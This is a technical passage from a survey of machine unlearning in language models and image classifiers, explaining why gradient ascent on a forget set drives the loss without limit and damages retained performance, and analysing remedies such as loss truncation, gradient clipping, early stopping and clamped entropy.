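The theorem assumes that the logits go to infinity, but does not prove that ascent on a deep network will take them there. Garg and colleagues add a second theorem, under stronger assumptions, in which the gradients in earlier layers also grow without limit. One assumption is that the layers in between never block the gradient completely. The proof needs more than this, because the gradient could still stay small if those layers passed on less and less of it.

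The theorems cover ascent alone, but the researchers measured similar growth with gradient difference. They used Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on TOFU's 20-author task and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights. Over 1,000 iterations, the size of the gradient reached about 100,000, compared with 10 to 100 when they bounded the adapters. The feedforward layers grew much more than the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. This run was much longer than the original TOFU experiments on the same task, which used about 60 updates.

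### When the retain loss sets a limit

In gradient difference, the retain loss could in principle stop the divergence. The objective λ·L_r − L_f can fall without limit only if L_f rises without limit, because L_r is never negative. Even then, the objective will not fall if λ·L_r rises by as much as L_f.

Take a classifier with two parameters, a and b, and two examples that both belong to the positive class. The retained example has features (1, 0) and the forgotten one (0, 1). Their features are orthogonal, so the model's output is a on the retained example and b on the forgotten one. The objective is

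λ·ln(1 + e^(−a)) − ln(1 + e^(−b))

If a is 5, the retain loss is 0.0067 for any b. With λ = 1, the objective is about −10 when b is −10 and −100 when b is −100. With λ = 100, it is about −9.3 and −99.3 for the same values of b. No retain weight λ can give this objective a lower limit, because the retain loss does not depend on b.

The opposite extreme is a pair of examples with identical features. Both losses are then the same function of a, and the objective becomes

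(λ − 1)·ln(1 + e^(−a))

With λ above 1, the objective cannot go below zero, but minimizing it trains the model on both examples, so the model forgets nothing. With λ = 1, the two terms cancel, and with λ below 1, the objective again has no lower limit.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the forgotten example has features (0.8, 0.6), so that it overlaps heavily with the retained one. Training can still lower b, which reduces the output on the forgotten example and leaves the retained one alone, so the objective is unbounded for every λ. But the ascent now also pulls a down, with a force that approaches 0.8, while the retain loss pushes it up with a force of λ(1 − p_r), where p_r is the probability of the retained example's correct class. The two forces balance when

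1 − p_r = 0.8/λ

With λ = 10, p_r settles at 0.92. With λ = 1, it settles at only 0.2, and when λ is below 0.8, it never settles and the retain loss also grows without limit. In this example, λ determines how much training damages the retained example, but no value of λ caps the forget loss.

For linear classifiers with two classes, there is an exact condition. Take any change in the parameters and measure how far it moves each example's output towards the wrong class, counting movement towards the right class as zero. Call the average over the forgotten examples A_f and the average over the retained ones A_r. The objective has a lower limit if and only if

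A_f ≤ λ·A_r

for every possible change. The reason is that each loss differs by at most ln 2 from the distance its output lies on the wrong side of zero, so for large changes only these distances matter. If some change harms a forgotten example and no retained one, no λ is large enough. A model with far more parameters than retained examples will usually allow such a change, though for a deep network the linear condition is only a guide.

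Some theory assumes that the retain loss stops the ascent. Yin and colleagues analyse models that have converged to a local minimum, where the retain loss keeps the probability of forgotten answers above some lower bound. For several newer losses, they can explain this bound by the way the forget loss's gradient shrinks. For gradient difference, they assume the bound without such an explanation. They then measured the margin for 14 methods on three sizes of model. In 41 of the 42 combinations, it stayed above the retrained reference's margin. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, where the margin fell below the reference's and the model lost its general ability. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also reports that models trained with a log-likelihood forget loss produced gibberish despite the retain term.

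### Limits in practice

One reason an actual model cannot reach an infinite loss is normalization. Most language models rescale the activations just before the output layer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that this places them on a sphere, so they cannot grow without limit. The first case of the theorem by Garg and colleagues therefore applies, and the loss can only go to infinity if the output weights or the normalization's scale factors do.

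If a developer freezes both, the logits have a maximum size, and so does the loss. Training with adapters often leaves both frozen. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, for example, attach adapters only to the attention and feedforward matrices. The maximum loss can still be far too high to help. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, a common form of normalization scales them to a vector of length 64. If the output weights of the correct token and a wrong one differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can be as large as 64. The loss can then be slightly above 64, compared with 11.8 for uniform guessing.

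A penalty on large parameters has a similar effect. In the example with orthogonal features, adding (μ/2)·b² to the objective gives it a minimum near b = −1/μ. With μ = 0.01, the forget loss at that minimum is about 100.

Finite precision limits the loss even less. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, which corresponds to a loss of 103. Software that calculates the loss directly from the logits can exceed that, because it doesn't need to store the probability. Rounding doesn't weaken the gradient on the correct token's logit either, because the gradient's size is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and this rounds to exactly 1 once p is below about 3 in 100 million.

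The ascent usually continues until training ends. Since the push on a suppressed token is still at full strength at that point, the final forget loss depends heavily on the step size and number of steps the developer chose.

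## How unlimited ascent damages the rest of the model

An unlimited forget loss does not in itself ruin a model. In principle, a model could become more and more wrong about one text and stay right about everything else. The usual explanation of collapse has four steps:

1. The push on a forgotten token stays at full strength even after the model has stopped predicting that token.
2. Forgotten and retained text depend on the same parameters, so the push also changes the model's output on retained text.
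3. The retain set is only a small sample of what the model should keep, so the retain loss corrects only some of these changes.
4. The remaining changes add up until training stops.

The persistent push from unlimited ascent follows from the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The rest of this explanation holds to varying degrees, depending on the model, the data and the length of training.

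### Ascent without a retain loss

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang and colleagues tried ascent alone on TOFU's 10-author task, with ten passes through the forget set. Model utility quickly fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell, which fits their view that ascent may first bring a model closer to the retrained reference and then move it far past. The forget set contained only invented authors, but the model's outputs on questions about the real world also moved rapidly away from the original model's, and its answers turned into gibberish. The model kept more of its utility with a forget loss whose gradient fades as the model forgets, which is evidence that ascent's persistent gradient causes the collapse.

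Ordinary descent has an end point that ascent lacks. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) explains why descent should not collapse a model. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence between the data and the model, so it is lowest when the model matches the data. A collapsed model gives nearly the same output everywhere, so it cannot match varied text. The paper's argument assumes that the model can fit the data and that training reaches the global minimum.

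In an extreme case cited by Shankar and colleagues, Pang and colleagues used ascent alone to make OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, forget Harry Potter. The model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, reached about 10⁷¹. This corresponds to a loss of about 163 per token, compared with less than 12 for uniform guessing.

But ascent alone does not always make the model collapse. Garg and colleagues quote results for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on passages from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, which tests whether a model reproduces its training text. Ascent cut the extraction score from 67.6 to 1.9, while accuracy on reasoning tests barely changed, from 49.8 to 49.7. The model did get worse at dialogue, where its score fell from 11.5 to 8.5, and its perplexity rose from 11.5 to 15.8. But it remained usable, so a gradient that never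 fades is not enough to ruin a model if training stops early.

### Shared parameters

A small step of ascent, with step size η, changes the retain loss by approximately

η · (g_r · g_f)

where g_r · g_f is the dot product of the retain and forget gradients. The step does harm when the dot product is positive. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) shows that this number also determines the least retained performance that a given amount of forgetting must cost, and that the cost rises with it. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) has a similar result for separate directions within a weight matrix. In any direction where the two gradients conflict strongly, an update that improves forgetting must worsen retention, and the reverse.

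Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, measured the overlap between the forget and retain gradients in an image generator with 675 million parameters. They wanted it to produce labrador retrievers when asked for golden retrievers. Before unlearning, the gradients' cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A small ascent step on the golden retrievers would therefore raise the retain loss at about 80% of the fastest rate possible for a step of that length. The two breeds look very similar, so most pairs of forget and retain sets probably overlap less.

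Overlap may not cause visible harm at first. A well-trained model is close to a minimum of the retain loss, where the retain gradient is nearly zero, so the first steps of ascent barely raise that loss. The gradient grows as the model moves away from the minimum, so each further step does more damage.

Some of the clearest evidence for language models comes from the results Garg and colleagues collected for Phi-1.5 on TOFU's 20-author task. When gradient difference trained only small adapters, the ROUGE score fell from 0.93 to 0.85 on the forgotten authors, but from 0.92 to 0.45 on the retained authors. The ascent acted only on questions about the forgotten authors, so the damage must have spread through parameters that both groups use. When gradient difference trained all the parameters, the score fell to 0.37 on the forgotten authors and 0.41 on the retained authors.

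### What the retain set misses

Training covers only part of even TOFU's own retain set. In Maini and colleagues' set-up, training for the 20-author task makes 2,000 random draws from 3,600 retained questions, so more than half of the questions never appear. The 2-author task uses 200 draws from 3,960 questions, and about 95% never appear. None of the retained questions cover what the model learned before it was trained on TOFU.

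In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example of what can happen to knowledge outside the retain set. They used ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set to make a model forget a document about Isaac Newton, then asked it when and where three people were born.

| Person | After 1 pass | After 5 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Newton (forget set) | Correct | Refusal | "Sorry", then "Christmas" over and over |
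| Aristotle (retain set) | Correct | Correct | Correct year, then "Christmas" over and over |
| Geoffrey Hinton (neither set) | Correct | Refusal | An apology, then "Christmas" over and over |

After five passes, the model seemed to do well on both sets, and only its answer about Hinton showed a problem. By the tenth pass, its answer about Aristotle had also failed despite the penalty. The repeated word comes from the forgotten answer, that Newton was born on Christmas Day, so ascent had not simply removed the word from the model's vocabulary.

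Three questions can illustrate the damage but are too few to measure it. The Challenger experiment by Peleg and colleagues is better evidence, because scores rose on the retained questions used in training but fell on similar unseen ones.

### How the damage adds up

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) estimates how each update during unlearning affects performance on other data. For some forget losses, the harm per step was small and steady but added up to a notable effect over many steps. Adding the ordinary retain loss reduced the harm, and adding a KL penalty reduced it further. This comparison used a forget loss whose gradient fades, so it can't show whether either term would limit the harm from ascent on cross-entropy.

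A small experiment by Mandal and Gottwald also clearly shows the effect of training too long. They took an image generator with 0.6 million parameters, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, and tried to make it forget the digit 1. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. The original generator scored 20.7. It scored 612.3 after ascent alone, and 266.9 after alternating between ascent on the 1s and descent on the other digits.

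Their training runs had 530 steps, but after five steps at most about 1% of the generated images showed the digit 1. Nearly all of the training therefore came after the generator had almost stopped producing that digit. A narrow retain set probably didn't cause the damage, because the descent steps used all nine other digits. However, ascent and descent used the same step size, and a larger one for descent might have worked better. On a bigger generator trained on photographs of faces, both methods became numerically unstable and produced white images.

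So the third step in the usual explanation is not always necessary, because strong enough ascent can damage the model's performance even on data that the retain loss covers.

### Whether the retain loss is enough

Researchers disagree about whether the retain loss only slows the divergence or brings the model to an equilibrium where the forget and retain gradients balance.

Garg and colleagues blame the ascent term for instability even in gradient difference, which includes a retain loss. In their run of 1,000 iterations, the weight changes in ordinary adapters kept growing and utility collapsed. With bounded adapters, the changes levelled off after about 300 iterations. Shankar and colleagues report that gradient difference with ordinary adapters diverged on a model with 70 billion parameters.

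The outlook is less bleak for runs of ordinary length. In the Phi-1.5 results, the original model had a utility of 0.52. Gradient difference on all the parameters left 0.36, while ascent alone left nothing. Ji and colleagues report the following utilities for a Llama-2 model, which started at 0.62:

| Authors to forget | Ascent alone | Gradient difference | KL variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
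| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The retain loss made almost no difference with 2 or 10 authors. With 20 authors, where ascent alone destroyed the model, it preserved little more than a quarter of the original utility. A larger forget set also means more training steps in each pass, so the table doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. Ascent alone on 10 authors left a utility of 0.37, whereas Zhang and colleagues found zero on the same task, probably because the two groups used different settings or stopped at different points.

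Yin and colleagues argue that training reaches an equilibrium where λ·g_r equals g_f. The average update is then zero, so more training of the same kind changes nothing. They infer that extra epochs would not suppress the forgotten answers any further. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient difference finished with a utility of 0.470, whereas ascent alone destroyed the model's utility within tens of steps.

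This result is consistent with an equilibrium but doesn't establish one, because the researchers measured the model only once, at the end of training, which can't show whether it had settled or was still changing slowly. For gradient difference, they also assume the limit on forgetting in their theory instead of deriving it, and their 8-billion-parameter model did collapse.

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, work out when a model will stay near its starting point. They assume that the original training reached an optimum where the gradient on every example is zero. Close to that point, the gradients depend only on how sharply each loss curves. Consider a single direction in parameter space, in which the retain loss has curvature h_r and the forget loss has curvature h_f. Leaving aside the randomness of batches, each step of gradient difference multiplies the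 model's distance from the optimum by

1 − η(λ·h_r − h_f)

For small steps, the distance shrinks if λ·h_r is greater than h_f and grows if it is smaller. Suppose η = 0.1, λ = 1 and h_f = 1.

| Retain curvature h_r | Factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | Distance halves in about 7 steps |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | Distance doubles in about 14 steps |
| 0 | 1.10 | Distance doubles in about 7 steps |

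A retain weight above 2 would stop the growth when h_r is 0.5, but no retain weight can stop it when h_r is 0, because the retain loss then has no effect in that direction. Random batches also add noise, especially when they are small, and this noise can make the model diverge even if the average factor is below 1.

The retain loss can therefore keep the model near its starting point only if the forget and retain sets curve the loss in similar directions, so that ascent and descent largely cancel. Otherwise nothing counteracts the ascent, and the model moves away. Chang and Khanna also find, for a small image network, that examples with more noise relative to the common signal are easier to unlearn, because their gradients have less in common with those of other examples.

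They count unlearning as failed if the model stays near the optimum and as successful if it leaves. But a collapsing model also leaves its optimum, so leaving is at best a necessary condition for success. Their analysis also applies only near the start, so it can't predict where the model ends up.

Yin and colleagues looked at outputs, whereas Garg and colleagues looked mainly at gradients and weights, so both can be right about the same model. In the earlier example with overlapping features, a retain weight of 10 held the retained item's probability steady while the forget loss and one of the parameters kept growing. The retained outputs alone would suggest an equilibrium, even though the weights were diverging.

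The condition for linear classifiers suggests that a few thousand retained texts are unlikely to keep a model with billions of parameters in full equilibrium. In long runs, the retain loss therefore more plausibly delays the damage than prevents it, though a short run with small steps may finish before the difference matters.

### Proofs for and against ascent

Some theory is more favourable to ascent. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a single ascent step can almost exactly undo the influence of one training example. Their result covers classifiers with two classes, either linear or with two layers, after long training has brought them close to a solution that separates the classes by a wide margin. The weights w of such a linear classifier are approximately a weighted sum of the m training examples:

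w = c₁y₁x₁ + c₂y₂x₂ + … + c_m·y_m·x_m

Here x_i is the list of features of example i, y_i is its label (1 or −1), and c_i is the size of its contribution. The gradient of the loss on example k is a multiple of y_k·x_k, so an ascent step of the right size subtracts c_k·y_k·x_k and leaves the sum over the other examples. If x_k is nearly orthogonal to the features of all the other examples, the classifier's outputs on them hardly change, and the new weights point in almost the same direction as those of a classifier retrained without example k.

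The output on the forgotten example is then close to zero, so the classifier gives each class a probability of about one half and the loss is about 0.69. If training subtracted the same amount again, the classifier would become confidently wrong about the example. The proof therefore supports ascent only up to a finite loss.

Two-layer networks need an extra argument, because a small change in the weights can switch neurons on or off for other examples. Melamed and colleagues construct a slightly corrected network in which the retained examples activate the same neurons as before. They show that the network after the ascent step is very close to this corrected one. They also prove that, on artificial data with two clusters, the unlearned network still classifies new points correctly with high probability.

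The conditions are strict. With ten training examples, the theorem for linear classifiers requires the dot product of any two examples to be at most 0.0025. For two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, it is typically about 0.03. The limit for two-layer networks is at least ten times lower than for linear classifiers.

The step size also matters. In a test with ten points in 1,000 dimensions, the unlearned network got worse when Melamed and colleagues moved the step size far from the value in their theorem. That value depends on how much the forgotten example contributed, so removing several examples requires a separate coefficient for each, whereas gradient difference gives them all the same weight.

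*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) analyses ascent alone in a small model where this problem does not arise. The artificial data is so symmetrical that, at any given time, the model gives the correct label the same score on every forgotten example. Unlike the real images that Georgiev and colleagues studied, these examples would therefore all reach a given target together, so a single stopping time could suit them all.

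Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, who did the main theoretical work against ascent, write in their abstract that such methods "frequently fail". Their main theoretical results concern random forget sets, logistic regression and small examples. Their evidence for deep image classifiers is experimental, and the main score in those experiments compares the models' predictions, not their internal representations. Others have overstated this work. Shankar and colleagues, for example, describe it as a proof that ascent "systematically fails to achieve forgetting in overparameterized networks" and leaves the internal representations largely intact.

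When the forget set consisted of ten random images, some runs of ascent alone appeared to succeed, coming close to the retrained models without breaking the classifier. But the researchers had to compare the results with models they had already retrained to find those runs, and they warn that searching over enough settings can create an illusion of unlearning. No run showed any sign of success when the forget set contained images that strongly influenced the classifier's predictions.

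The positive and negative proofs are compatible because they assume different things about the data. Melamed and colleagues require every example to be nearly orthogonal to every other. In the logistic regression of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, forgotten and retained examples can share a feature, and when they do, ascent moves the model away from the retrained one. Text usually has such overlaps. On TOFU's 20-author task, Yin and colleagues found that about 44% of the pairs of neighbouring words in the forget set also occur in the retain set.

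## Loss truncation

Loss truncation stops the ascent on a forgotten token once its loss reaches a chosen value, the *cap* c. Let ℓ_i be the cross-entropy loss on the i-th token of the forget batch. Truncated gradient difference minimizes

λ·L_r − mean of min(ℓ_i, c)

where min(ℓ_i, c) is the smaller of the two numbers. While a token's loss is below c, this is ordinary gradient difference. Above c, min(ℓ_i, c) equals c whatever the parameters are, so its gradient is zero and the token adds nothing to the ascent.

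The retain loss is never negative and the average capped loss is at most c, so the objective cannot fall below −c. The results on runaway ascent therefore no longer apply directly. Garg and colleagues assume that ascent drives the logits to infinity, and the proof in *Negative Preference Optimization* relies on a gradient that never weakens, but a capped token contributes no gradient.

The change to the training code is small:

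```
repeat for each training step:
    draw a forget batch F and a retain batch R
    loss_f = cross-entropy of every answer token in F
    loss_r = mean cross-entropy on R
    objective = λ * loss_r - mean(minimum(loss_f, c))
    take one optimizer step that lowers the objective
```

The mean includes the forgotten tokens above the cap, so the total ascent weakens as more tokens reach the cap. If the code averaged over only the uncapped tokens, then once 5 of 100 tokens remained below the cap, each of those 5 would get 20 times as much weight.

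In the Mira Voss example, a retrained model had a loss of 3.9 on "Oslo". With c = 3.9, the first seven steps of ascent are the same as before and bring the loss to 3.36. The eighth step raises it to 5.18, and the ascent stops. Without the cap, the loss would keep rising. The loss overshoots c by 1.3 because the example uses a large step size.

Once the ascent stops, the retain loss can repair some of the damage. In the earlier example with overlapping features, the retained item depended on parameter a and the forgotten one on both a and b. With λ = 1 and no cap, the retained item's probability settled at only 0.2. With a cap, the retain loss raises a once the forget loss reaches c. This brings the forget loss slightly below c, so the ascent briefly resumes and lowers both parameters. With small steps, each cycle raises a and lowers b overall. The forget loss stays near c while the retained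 item's probability climbs towards 1.

The retain loss can likewise bring a token's loss back to the cap after it overshoots, but only if the retained data depends on some of the same parameters. Otherwise the token's loss stays where the last step left it.

### An example in both sets

The forget and retain sets sometimes contain the same text, for instance when a retained web page quotes a passage from a book that the developer wants to remove. If one example with loss ℓ makes up both sets, the objective without a cap is (λ − 1)·ℓ. With a cap, it is

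λ·ℓ − min(ℓ, c)

The objective still equals (λ − 1)·ℓ when ℓ is below the cap c, but above the cap it equals λ·ℓ − c, which rises with ℓ for every positive λ.

| Retain weight | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | The loss grows without limit | The loss settles at c |
| λ = 1 | Nothing changes | Nothing changes below c, and a higher loss falls back to c |
| λ above 1 | The model relearns the example | The model relearns the example |

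With λ = 0.5 and c = 8, for example, the objective is −1 at a loss of 2, −4 at a loss of 8 and −2 at a loss of 12, so the minimum is at the cap. The cap therefore determines how much the model forgets the example, though whether it forgets the example at all depends on the retain weight.

In a real dataset, the sizes of the two sets also matter, because L_r and L_f are averages. If a question appeared in both sets of TOFU's 20-author task, it would be one of 3,600 retained questions and one of 400 forgotten ones, so with λ = 1 it would behave like the shared example with λ = 1/9. The net push on its loss would be upward with a strength of 8/9 below the cap, and downward with a strength of 1/9 above it. The loss would hover around c, and a step that overshot would take about eight steps to undo. To make the model keep this question, a developer would need a λ above 9.

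### Capping tokens, answers or batches

The cap can apply to each token, the average over each answer, or the average over the whole batch, and these choices can give very different results. Suppose an answer has two tokens with losses of 0.5 and 20, and the cap is 8. The model still gives the first token a probability of 0.61, but it gives the second a probability of only about two in a billion.

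| Cap applies to | Forget term | Ascent on the first token | Ascent on the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token | (0.5 + 8)/2 = 4.25 | Continues | Stops |
| The average | min(10.25, 8) = 8 | Stops | Stops |

A cap on the average stops all ascent even though the model has not forgotten the first token. It can also let ascent continue on a token that the model has already forgotten. If the losses were 0.5 and 12, their average of 6.25 would be under the cap and ascent would continue on both tokens. The gradient has a magnitude of 0.39 on the first token's logit and nearly 1 on the second's, so most of the further rise in loss would come from the second token.

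Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, observed a similar problem in a classifier. They first raised its loss on the forget set. Then they trained it on closely related retained examples, removing from each update any component that would change the average forget loss. The average stayed steady, but accuracy on the forget set kept rising, because the loss dropped to nearly zero on forget-set examples that resembled the retained ones and rose on others.

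To fix this, they penalize changes in the whole distribution of losses. They sort the forget losses before and after, and take the average squared difference between the two lists. This limits how many forgotten examples the classifier can get right again. A correct prediction among n classes has a loss of at most ln n, which is 3.0 for 20 classes. If every forgotten example starts with a loss of at least 8, the loss of each one that becomes correct must fall by at least 5, which adds at least 25 to the sum of squares. If the average squared difference is 1, at most 4% of the examples can be correct.

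A cap on each token avoids the problem with averages, but it treats all words alike. In "Mira Voss lives in Oslo", a model never trained on text about Mira Voss would still give "in" a high probability after "lives". Capped ascent on every token pushes "in" to the same low probability as "Oslo", which probably harms the model's grammar elsewhere.

### Choosing the cap

One natural choice for the cap is the loss of uniform guessing, which is ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens, or about 11.8 for 128,000 tokens. A token with a higher loss than this cannot be the model's first choice, because some other token must have a higher probability. But a well-informed cap for text is usually much lower. On TOFU, the retrained reference has a loss of about 2 per token, so a cap of 11.8 allows training to raise the loss far above the reference's.

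The loss of a retrained reference model matches the goal of unlearning better. Benchmarks supply such a model, but a developer who had one in practice would not need to unlearn anything. The developer could instead use the original model's loss on comparable text it has never seen, such as articles published after its training for news, or questions about newly invented authors for TOFU. This takes almost no computation, but how well it works depends on how comparable the new text is.

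Either way, the same number applies to many different tokens. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.135, which is much too high for an unfamiliar surname and much too low for the word "in". A separate cap for each token would solve this, but setting those caps would require the same missing targets that Georgiev and colleagues tried to predict for image classifiers.

If the cap is too low, the model can still give the answer. At any cap below ln 2 (about 0.69), a token that has just reached the cap has more than half the probability and remains the model's first choice. It can also remain the first choice at higher caps if the model spreads the remaining probability over many tokens. If the cap is too high, a short run may never reach it, so the cap has no effect. A longer run may leave losses so high that someone could use them to tell which texts the developer removed.

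*SAUL* (2026) constrains the level of forgetting with a threshold. In the main version, the threshold is a value of the forget cross-entropy, which is a poor direct measure of how many answers the model has forgotten. An alternative version uses the margin between the correct token and the most likely wrong one. Its threshold lies between 0 and 1, and a developer can read it as the share of forgotten sequences that the model should fail to reproduce exactly. Cross-entropy is still useful for checking the retain set, because a loss below 0.69 proves that the model ranks the correct token first. A high loss proves that the model ranks another token first only if it exceeds ln V, where V is the vocabulary size.

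*PURGE* (Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) tests the uniform-guessing cap on image classifiers. Its unlearning method offers a choice of forget losses, including ascent capped at ln K for K classes. If the loss on a forget batch reaches ln K, that step trains only on retained images. In one test, the model had to forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, so the cap was 2.3. Accuracy on the forgotten class was still 52.6% after a few passes, but a longer run brought it to 0%, with 93.7% accuracy on the retained training images.

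The longer run did poorly on privacy. A membership inference attack for distinguishing the forgotten training images from unseen images of the same class had an AUC of 0.243. The ideal is 0.5, and an attacker who reversed every guess would reach 0.757. The capped ascent had apparently made the forgotten images look less familiar to the classifier than images it had never seen.

Uniform guessing was also a questionable target for this task. Jawandhia and colleagues aim for 10% accuracy on the forgotten class, but they quote a result of 0% for a classifier retrained without it. Such a classifier was never trained to predict that label, so its loss on those images could be far above ln K, the loss of uniform guessing. That loss may be too low a cap for removing a whole class, although it is far too high for TOFU.

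### Gradient clipping and early stopping

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit. This limits how far the model moves in one step, but not over many steps. Late in the Mira Voss example, the gradient on the logits has a length of about 1.4, and the loss rises by nearly 2 per step. Clipping the gradient to a length of 0.5 would slow the rise to about 0.7 per step, but the loss would still have no upper limit. The smaller ascent step size in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* also slows the ascent without stopping it.

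Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, use a stricter form of clipping for image generators. At every step, they rescale the ascent term so that its gradient is about 10% as long as the gradient of the loss that preserves quality. Even if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, about 90% of the quality-preserving gradient remains, so a small enough step always lowers that loss. The rescaling does not stop the forget loss from continuing to rise.

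Their method worked well over 60 steps of training on a generator of celebrity faces. They took one face at a time, added noise to it and had the generator reconstruct it. The similarity to the original fell from 0.87 to 0.32 in the simplest successful version, and the Fréchet inception distance improved from 30.3 to 20.1. With ascent alone, the similarity fell to 0.02 but the distance rose to 334.3. The comparison shows that limiting the step can be enough when the run is short, but it doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because ascent alone also lacks the term that preserves quality.

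Early stopping limits the length of the run instead of the forget loss. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) reports that developers typically limit gradient ascent to a few passes through the data to avoid collapse. But early stopping ends the ascent on every example at once, although some examples reach the right loss much sooner than others, and it also ends training on the retain set. Truncation stops the ascent on each token separately, while the retain loss can continue to repair damage.

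One advantage of early stopping over a cap on the forget loss is that it can depend on a direct measure of damage. Jawandhia and colleagues stop training when accuracy on the forgotten class falls to chance, or when the retain loss exceeds four or five times its starting value. The timing has to be precise. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, accuracy on a forgotten class dropped from 99.8% to 0% within a single pass through the data. With checks every 50 batches, training stopped when that accuracy was 7.3%, and accuracy on the retained images was 98.5% instead of 96.8%.

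### Damage that a cap does not prevent

A single large step can jump far past the cap. If the step size in the Mira Voss example is 10 instead of 1, the first step brings the loss to 1.2 and the second to 13.7. A cap of 3.9 would then stop the ascent, but the second step would already have changed the parameters. Gradient clipping prevents such jumps, so it makes sense to use it together with the cap.

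Most optimizers also keep a running average of past gradients, so a token's earlier gradients still influence the next few updates after it reaches the cap. Jawandhia and colleagues describe the same weakness in another part of their method, which removes harmful components from each new gradient but not from this running average.

The forget loss L_f can still rise above c, even though the objective can't go below −c. The cap removes the gradient of a token that reaches it, but ascent on similar tokens still below the cap can raise that token's loss further.

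The most serious gap in truncation is that it doesn't prevent damage while the forget loss is below the cap, where the ascent is as strong as it would be without one. In the Phi-1.5 results on TOFU, gradient difference with small adapters halved the ROUGE score on the retained authors while the model could still reproduce most of the answers it was meant to forget. The loss on most of the tokens in the forget set was therefore probably well below any sensible cap, and a cap would have made little difference to that run.

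Some damage is unrelated to the size of the loss. In early runs of PURGE on CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell to 21.6% within a few hundred steps. The cause was batch normalization, a part of the network that keeps running averages of its activations. Each forget batch contained images from only one class, and these overwrote the averages for all the others. Freezing the averages solved the problem.

### Capped losses in practice

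Capped ascent predates its use in language models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, train image classifiers to work on one kind of data, the source domain, and fail on another, the target domain. The aim is to let a model's owner restrict its use. In its basic form, their objective is

L_S − min(β, α·L_A)

where L_S is the loss on the source domain and L_A is the loss on the data where the classifier should fail. They set α to 0.1 and β to 1. Dividing the objective by α gives 10·L_S − min(10, L_A), which is truncated gradient difference with λ = 10 and a cap of 10 on the average loss. They explain that without the bound, L_A could dominate the objective and disturb convergence.

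The full version multiplies L_A by a second capped term, which measures the distance between the classifier's internal features in the two domains. In one test, the source domain was MNIST-M (handwritten digits on varied backgrounds) and the target domain was MNIST (plain handwritten digits). An ordinary classifier got 97.0% right on the target, and the restricted one got 11.7%, close to guessing. Accuracy on the source domain fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

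Wang and colleagues also varied α between 0.01 and 0.5. If β stayed at 1, the equivalent λ and cap both fell from 100 to 2 as α increased. In three tests with a known target domain, target accuracy stayed between 8.7% and 14.5%. Source accuracy fell by about a point or less in two of the tests and by 5 points in the third, from 88.0% to 83.0%. The method is evidently not very sensitive to these settings, but the tests can't separate the effects of the cap and the weight.

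*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) surveys the methods that followed. Its general formula subtracts the target loss without a cap, and the survey notes that maximizing this loss can cause convergence problems. Several later methods avoid ascent and train towards a chosen wrong answer instead. Wang and colleagues had found that retraining on 30% of the source data did not undo the restrictions, but later work cited in the survey undid them with less than 10%.

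In unlearning, Cheng and colleagues replace the forget loss with min(C, cross-entropy) to keep the loss on individual examples from becoming too large. They set C to 10 for two image datasets and to 5 for ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless sentences. These caps are well above the loss from uniform guessing, which is 3.0 and 2.3 on the image datasets and 0.69 on ToxiGen. At a loss of 10, the correct class has a probability of about 0.00005. The high caps fit their stated aim of making the model as wrong as possible on the forget set rather than matching a retrained model.

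In *Forgetting to Witness*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) include a maximum loss in a method for federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. They describe this constant as the strength of the wish to forget, and use a gradually shrinking step size as a separate safeguard.

### Clamped entropy in BLADE

BLADE, the language-model method of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, applies the same idea to a different loss. It raises the entropy of the model's output on forgotten text until it reaches a threshold. The entropy at a position is H = −Σ p_i·ln p_i, which is 0 if one token has all the probability and ln V if all V tokens are equally likely. The forget loss, which BLADE minimizes, is

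mean of max(0, τ·ln V − H)

with τ = 0.7. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the threshold is about 8.2. Above it, the loss at that position is zero and so is its gradient.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues prove that this loss always lies between 0 and τ·ln V. They also show that the size of the gradient at each position is at most (2B + ln V)·G, where B is the largest absolute value of a logit and G limits how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. Finally, they show that the retain loss alone determines the parameters at any stationary point where every forgotten position is above the threshold.

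They contrast these bounds with the unbounded loss of gradient ascent, but the contrast depends partly on their assumptions. If no logit can exceed B in magnitude, cross-entropy is also bounded, by 2B + ln V. Entropy never exceeds ln V, even without a threshold. The threshold matters mainly because the gradient is zero above it.

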